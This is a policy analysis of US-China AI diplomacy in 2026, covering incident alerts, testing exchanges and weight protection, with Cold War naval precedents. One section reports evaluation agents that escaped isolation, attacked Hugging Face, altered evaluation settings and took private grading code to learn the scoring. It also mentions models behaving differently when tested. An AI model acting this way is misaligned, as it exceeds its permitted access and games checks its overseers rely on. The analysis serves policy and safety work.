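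The US and Soviet navies handled complaints quietly. When a crew broke the rules, the offended navy recorded the incident and, if it was serious enough, contacted the other navy through an attaché. The American staff stamped papers for the annual review "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, told the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had violated the agreement and said he would be punished. Schoette said he had never heard of anything like it in arms control.

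Linkage threatened this agreement from the American side too. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. American officials alleged six violations between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary INCSEA celebrations* (2022) recounts that Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow on 12 May. President Carter had already responded to the invasion by asking the Senate to delay its vote on a strategic arms treaty. The naval agreement survived, and officers were still reviewing it with Russia decades later, apart from a gap in 2020 that the US Navy attributes to the pandemic.

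It is hard to say how many collisions the agreement prevented. Warner wrote that it had greatly reduced incidents, but he had negotiated it, and both navies had other reasons to be careful.

### How far the Soviet cases carry over

By 1970 the Soviet navy was following American carriers across several oceans, and crews on both sides could die in a collision the other caused. American and Chinese forces mostly meet near China, where rules for encounters protect American aircrews and restrain the Chinese pilots who want them to leave. Harassment makes American surveillance harder, and Beijing would give up that pressure if it followed strict rules. The two countries' interests may become more alike as Chinese ships and aircraft operate further from home, where China will also want others to keep their distance.

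The two militaries also handle complaints privately less often than they used to. The Pentagon's release of intercept videos in 2023 may have put useful pressure on Beijing, but a Chinese admiral would find it much harder to admit a pilot's mistake once the footage was public. The two militaries still keep the discussions at their maritime meetings confidential.

The larger difference for AI is that only one side may see the accident. When two ships nearly collide, both crews know it and can film it. When a laboratory loses control of a model inside its own network, the other government sees nothing. A closer Soviet precedent is a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That duty has a fairly clear trigger and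 a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but neither is true of most AI accidents.

The role of the naval officers may carry over better to AI talks. The officers shared a profession and a fear of collisions, and they could discuss a bad manoeuvre without discussing Afghanistan. Professional AI model testers share something similar.

### Limits of the comparison

The 11 cases in the table are too few to isolate a cause, since the seven proposed causes can combine in 128 ways even if each is treated as simply present or absent. The cases also aren't independent, because a single decision in Beijing in August 2022 interrupted several kinds of talks at once.

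The causes also tend to occur together. The maritime agreement has a signed text, a yearly meeting and officers in charge, and it is very easy to keep. No case has only one of these features. Governments may be more willing to sign formal texts and hold regular meetings when the promises are easy to keep.

Much of the evidence on compliance is secret, and most of what is public comes from the United States. American agencies count missile shipments, intrusions and intercepts, and American officials describe hotline calls that went unanswered. China publishes too little for anyone to judge American conduct in the same detail. If both sides kept a hotline conversation private, it would not appear in the table.

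The results also depend on which event is counted as the first crisis. If the change of American president in 2017 had been counted as the cyber pledge's first crisis, the pledge would have survived it, because Trump's officials renewed the pledge that October. The laboratory exchanges survived their first crisis, over Taiwan in 1996, but ended three years later. Surviving one crisis is weak evidence that an agreement will survive the next, especially if the next concerns a different issue.

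### The 2026 AI commitments in the same terms

None of the AI commitments of 2026 has been through a serious crisis, so the last column here gives the nearest older case instead.

| Commitment and form | Precision | Can the other side see a breach? | Cost of breaking it | Body responsible | Nearest older case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue: matching passages in two separate lists | One exchange due in November 2026; no schedule after that | Yes, unless a talk at a summit counts | None stated | US Treasury and China's trade negotiators | First AI talks, 2023 |
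| Incident channel: the same two lists | No definition of an incident | Only if the incident comes out another way | None stated | None named | Telephone links |
| Humans involved in military decisions: Bessent's account | Several versions | No | None stated | None named | Promise not to target each other |

The dialogue has started better than the Geneva talks did, mainly because Chinese officials wanted it. Judging by how past talks were linked to other disputes, that interest is the dialogue's best protection. The protection would weaken if Beijing decided it gained nothing from the talks, as Chinese officials seem to have decided about the nuclear consultations.

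The AI dialogue still lacks what made the maritime meetings easy to resume. The two governments have done more on trade, which matters more to them. They agreed on a Board of Trade in May, put it into operation in September and held its first formal meeting on 13 November, with a working group on farm goods to follow. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of the September results in which the presidents "give instructions" for officials to implement the trade outcomes, but the item on AI contains no such instruction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may prefer to begin with something easy that builds trust.

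The Korea Times took the "next exchange" in the White House fact sheet to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If the two governments read it that way too, the timing of the dialogue depends on when Trump and Xi meet. They expect to meet four times in 2026, more than any earlier pair of US and Chinese presidents has met in a year.

The history of hotlines suggests which messages the incident channel is likely to carry. A government has a strong reason to send a warning when it fears that the other will mistake its runaway software for an attack and retaliate. Johnson faced a similar risk. A government has much less reason to report an accident that the other side would not otherwise notice. If the older hotlines are a guide, complaints are the least likely to get a prompt answer.

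The military pledge will probably last, in the sense that neither government will renounce it and nobody will be able to show a breach. The targeting promise has lasted in the same way.

Several disputes could be the first test of the AI dialogue. The American chip restrictions of 16 November also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Analysts told CNA that shifting politics in Washington could strain relations further. A large arms sale to Taiwan would show whether Beijing treats the AI dialogue as it treated the nuclear consultations. The trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the economic talks stop, the AI dialogue will have no forum, because its only confirmed session was part of those talks.

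## Proposals for the next summit and the obstacles to them

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced any plan to discuss AI there. Officials and researchers have proposed ways to fill gaps in the autumn agreements, and a few of these proposals are small enough for the presidents to settle in one meeting.

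### Trade comes first in Miami

The wider G20 meeting is unlikely to do much about AI. Two delegates said in July that American negotiators wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade" (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). One complained that the Americans regarded the event as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". The agenda may have changed since then, but Trump still opposes global AI rules.

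The presidents already have a lot to discuss when they meet. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports and decide what happens to the trade truce, which ends on 10 January 2027. Varela's *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Wang Yi discussed Xi's visit by telephone on 12 November, so diplomats have had some part in preparing it. The Congress that Americans elected in November takes office on 3 January, a week before the truce ends.

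With so little time, the most realistic AI result would be a date for the next talks and a list of the officials responsible. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped that the November round would turn the talks into "a structured ongoing dialogue" and give the two sides a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thought both goals feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the November round did not take place, which seems quite possible, both goals remain unmet.

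### When to send an alert

Bessent said in early October that he planned to propose a way for the two governments to notify each other when something goes wrong with AI, and that he expected Beijing to agree. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the September talks covered AI agents that escape control and non-state actors that use AI for cyber or biological threats.

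Neither government has yet published a procedure for alerts, and specialists disagree about how much to define at the start. Chan suggests "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add more. The industry analyst Paul Triolo goes further and wants the two governments to agree on red lines covering cyberattacks that use AI, biological threats, military systems that escalate a conflict by themselves, stolen models and misuse by outside groups. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reply that red lines should wait until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

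Chan's approach requires so little that neither government could break its word, but it would still give officials practice in exchanging messages. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives, and routine messages about known incidents would be an easy way to build one. But a channel that carries only incidents already reported in the press gives no warning. Under Triolo's approach, a government that stayed silent about a listed event would be in breach, and the other government would find out if a victim, a company employee or an outside researcher later described the event.

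A short rule could combine some of each. A government might have to send an alert when an AI system is acting on computers outside its owner's network, people in both countries rely on those computers, and the owner cannot yet confirm that the system has stopped. Engineers could check these three conditions within hours, but they could not decide as quickly whether an incident threatens national security, which was the test in the American proposal of September.

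### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it believed it had isolated. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on the others' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

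Under the rule above, the break-in should have triggered an alert. Beijing had a stake in it even though the attacker and the victim were both outside China. Chinese companies publish their models on Hugging Face and developers everywhere download them, so an intruder with enough access could in principle replace a model's files with altered ones. METR's findings suggest that the agents were after something else, but nobody could have been sure of that on the first day.

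OpenAI would have had to start the alert, because it had the agents' records and could shut the agents down. It would tell the US government, specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the report, and a duty officer would then write to Beijing. OpenAI should not send the message itself, because China would mainly want to know whether the American government had ordered the attack, and a company cannot answer that for the government.

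Sending three messages would have worked better than waiting for a full explanation. An official who waited would have sent the alert in late August, when the public learned the details anyway.

| When | What the message could say | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours of confirming the break-in | Agents built by an American company have left a test and entered an AI hosting service. No government directed them, and the company is shutting them down. | The model's name and the software flaw the agents used |
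| Once the agents have stopped | When the attack began and ended, roughly how many agents took part, which internet addresses they used and what users of the service should check | How the company isolates its tests, and any flaw that nobody has yet repaired |
| After the investigation | In general terms, why the isolation failed and what the company has changed | Grading code, test questions and the model's scores |

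The internet addresses would probably be the most useful information to share. Chinese network defenders could search their own records for the same traffic and would know that it did not come from an American military unit. They could also use the addresses to check part of the American account, which would ease the disbelief that the experts in the "Green-Land" exercise had expected. The software flaw would be the most dangerous information to share, because a recipient could exploit it before anyone fixed it. Once a fix exists, Hugging Face or the software's maintainers can publish it for everyone.

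The company's fear of lawsuits might be a bigger obstacle than the secrets. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company that expects such a lawsuit will hesitate to put an early and possibly mistaken account in writing. Congress could reduce that fear by barring plaintiffs from using the first notice as evidence, but critics would object that this protects careless companies.

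Bessent has described another incident in which, by his account, the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Using the channel in that case would have meant Americans warning Beijing about a leak of China's own secrets. A warning would have built a great deal of trust, but American intelligence officers might well have preferred to say nothing and keep reading the leaked data.

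### Comparing tests before release

Bessent wants the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, and MacCarthy and Schonander have made the most detailed proposal for how to do it. They would start with a short list of dangers, including help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Specialists from agencies in both countries would meet often and explain how they test for each danger and what they do when a model fails.

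Sheehan suggests subjects more closely related to the July break-in, including how to build a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) that can contain a capable model, and how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognizes a test. Testers can check for this difference by giving the model the same task in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, then comparing the results. Either side could explain such methods without handing over a model.

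In this design, neither government's safety work would depend on the other's. Sheehan calls the approach "parallel", and MacCarthy and Schonander stress that nobody should trade a concession for a test. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further and aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Lewis would begin with standards and principles.

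The parallel approach is easier to start, but it creates no duty that either government could breach. American testers would notice only if their Chinese counterparts sent diplomats or repeated published papers. They could learn more if both teams tested the same published Chinese model, each following the other's written instructions. Widely different results would mean that at least one team had left something out of its instructions.

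### Criminals, terrorists and published models

Bessent's first stated aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Treasury has its own reason to care about this. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would make it harder for them to send money.

The two governments could begin by agreeing to help each other respond to attacks on banks and payment systems. Each would promise to answer requests for help within a fixed number of days, as the 2015 cybercrime guidelines tried to arrange. The requesting government would easily notice a breach, because no answer would arrive by the deadline. But an answer may not help much if the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately, because a company can look up which customer used its model for an attack only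 if the model ran on the company's own computers.

To prevent misuse, the two governments would also have to deal with the models that Chinese companies publish. Bessent complained to Axios that anyone could import Chinese models with 80 or 90 per cent of the power of American ones, "without guardrails". MacCarthy and Schonander accept that nobody yet knows how to secure a published model and think the two countries should work on the problem together. They warn against pressing China to stop publishing, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. The demand would also be awkward for an administration that encourages American companies to publish their own models.

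China may soon have a legal means of checking models before export. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

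The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. If officials tested a model for dangerous abilities before licensing its release, that would largely meet Bessent's request, and Beijing could present the step as its own policy, as it did with its missile export rules in 2002. But a simplified licence may be little more than a form, and the ministry also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

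### Protecting model weights

Triolo's red line on model theft could go further than the 2015 cyber pledge by ruling out the theft of unreleased weights for any purpose, including military use. Intelligence services on both sides would probably resist this because they would want to examine the best foreign models.

The two governments might more easily agree to share ways of protecting model weights from criminals, since some of these methods reveal nothing about the model. For instance, a company can limit how many employees have access to the files, or cap how fast data can leave its network so that copying a large model takes long enough for somebody to notice.

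Theft sometimes leaves traces on the victim's network, as it did in the cyber cases. Testers might also recognize a stolen model if someone offered it to the public, because an exact copy would answer thousands of questions almost identically to the original. They could not do this if a military laboratory kept the copy to itself.

A promise on weights would mainly benefit American companies, which keep their strongest models private, so Beijing would want something in return. The promise also would not settle Washington's dispute with Moonshot, because a company can train a model on another model's output without accessing that model's weights.

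### Putting human control in writing

The easiest problem to fix in Miami is that Bessent has described the Shenzhen pledge but China has said nothing about it. The two governments could publish the same sentence about the pledge in their separate lists of results, as they did for the AI dialogue. American and Chinese security experts proposed further safeguards for military AI in September, but the governments would first need a sentence about the pledge that both acknowledge.

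MacCarthy and Schonander regard the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model for this kind of result. They think each government had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Such a statement is quick to produce but changes nothing at first.

The administration would have to choose among the three versions Bessent gave in a single interview before it could write the sentence. China already called for human control of weapon systems in a 2021 position paper, but it has stated the principle jointly with the United States only for nuclear weapons. Outsiders could not see a breach, though the two militaries could make one slightly more visible by exchanging their unclassified rules on AI in weapons each year, since a government that deleted a rule would then have to explain why. This exchange would fit naturally in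 their unfinished memorandum on crisis communication, because the officers negotiating it belong to the organizations that would have to comply.

### The American case against deeper talks

Some Americans fear that Beijing will use AI talks to loosen chip controls. They can cite a Reuters report, published during the Beijing summit in May, that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips per customer. Rubio defended keeping the best American technology at home, saying it would be "dumb" to sell it to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it".

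The approvals came before the AI dialogue existed, however, and the trade negotiations explain them better. American officials kept chip controls out of the alert proposal in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November Washington tightened the controls three days before a summit. McGuire, who wants tougher controls, doubts that they would rule out cooperation on safety and agrees that the AI talks should leave chips out. The danger would grow if the truce were about to collapse and Trump wanted a quick bargain, because the same negotiators handle both subjects.

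Another objection is that American experts would reveal what their models can do. Former officials reply in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks also show Washington China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is only half convincing, because China would learn about the United States from the same exchanges. American testers can already download and examine most Chinese models, while Chinese testers cannot download the best American ones. American officials know much less about how Chinese agencies decide that a model is safe, so Washington would benefit more from talks that concentrate on procedures than from talks about capabilities.

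Others worry that cooperation would slow the country that is ahead. This applies to McGuire's proposal, which would limit American models too, but hardly to an exchange of test methods. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmarks, down from about 9 per cent in May. A short American pause could end such a small lead. But the small gap also means that an accident with a Chinese model would be about as dangerous as one with an American model, so Americans have more reason to care how China tests. Bessent said "Well, then they should slow down" when Axios asked him about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models.

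### Chinese doubts about American offers

The Fudan analysis calls chip policy the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. On this view, a government that wants to cooperate on AI should not also try to deny its partner the chips needed to build it. Washington will sell some chips, but on conditions that trouble Beijing. Under American rules of January 2026, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which has raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Bessent takes the shortage of Chinese orders for the H200 as a sign that China is building its own chips, while the Fudan analysis attributes it to the conditions.

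Chip licences are easier to observe than safety practices, but they don't measure safety. An American official can want China to have weaker computers and still want it to avoid a disaster with the ones it has. China's own draft export controls weaken the complaint further, since Beijing would now restrict AI technology while inviting others to cooperate on it. Chinese officials have complained about the US controls but kept talking. Days after the Washington summit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States important for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

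China's exclusion from American models is a more specific grievance. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it invited selected organizations to use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems. By July about 150 organizations in 15 countries had joined, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should help contain a danger when Chinese banks are not allowed to use the best tools to defend against it.

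Washington has a good reason to refuse access to the model, because attackers could use it too, but a weaker reason to withhold repairs. Chinese and American banks run some of the same software, and an agreement to warn both countries' defenders as soon as a repair is ready would require the United States to give up very little. The warnings could go through the incident channel, which would give Beijing a practical reason to keep it open.

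The Fudan analysis also raises concerns about Bessent's plan to write American values into the talks and spread them around the world, describing it as an attempt to set global norms. The parallel approach partly addresses this concern because each side would describe its own practices without having to adopt the other's. China has itself proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such plans separate from the bilateral talks.

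### Politics in Washington and Beijing

Chinese AI models have become a domestic issue in the United States. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies like the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called their growing use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

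The two countries could still discuss safety under such a ban, and the report gives Washington another reason to learn how Chinese developers test their models. But the ban would make joint work harder to defend. If an American agency tested a Chinese model with Chinese colleagues and found it safe, critics could accuse the agency of promoting it.

The president can hold AI talks without asking Congress, but Congress can limit what comes of them. It could refuse to fund joint work, as it did with some nuclear safety cooperation in the 1990s, or write chip controls into law so that no president could trade them away. In the spring the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Some committees will also have new chairs,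 who may have different priorities.

The administration is divided too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described Cabinet splits over how to respond to the scandal about advanced American chips reaching China. Bessent has played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, saying everyone follows Trump's instructions. If that is so, the AI talks depend on Trump's continued interest, and he could drop them as easily as his administration dropped Biden's dialogue in 2025.

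Chinese leaders have their own reasons for caution, though they face no hostile legislature. In September China's spy chief warned that AI could feed information and "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. Fear of losing control over information gives the security services reason to want stricter control of AI and to distrust an exchange that brings American specialists close to Chinese systems. Chinese companies that have won users abroad by publishing their models have an interest in keeping any new licensing light.

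Chan believes that Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage on AI. Xi gave them one by agreeing to the dialogue. A Chinese delegation would probably need fresh approval for anything more specific, such as a definition of an incident or a sentence about conventional weapons. It would be unlikely to get that approval in time if an American proposal reached Beijing only a few days before the Miami summit.
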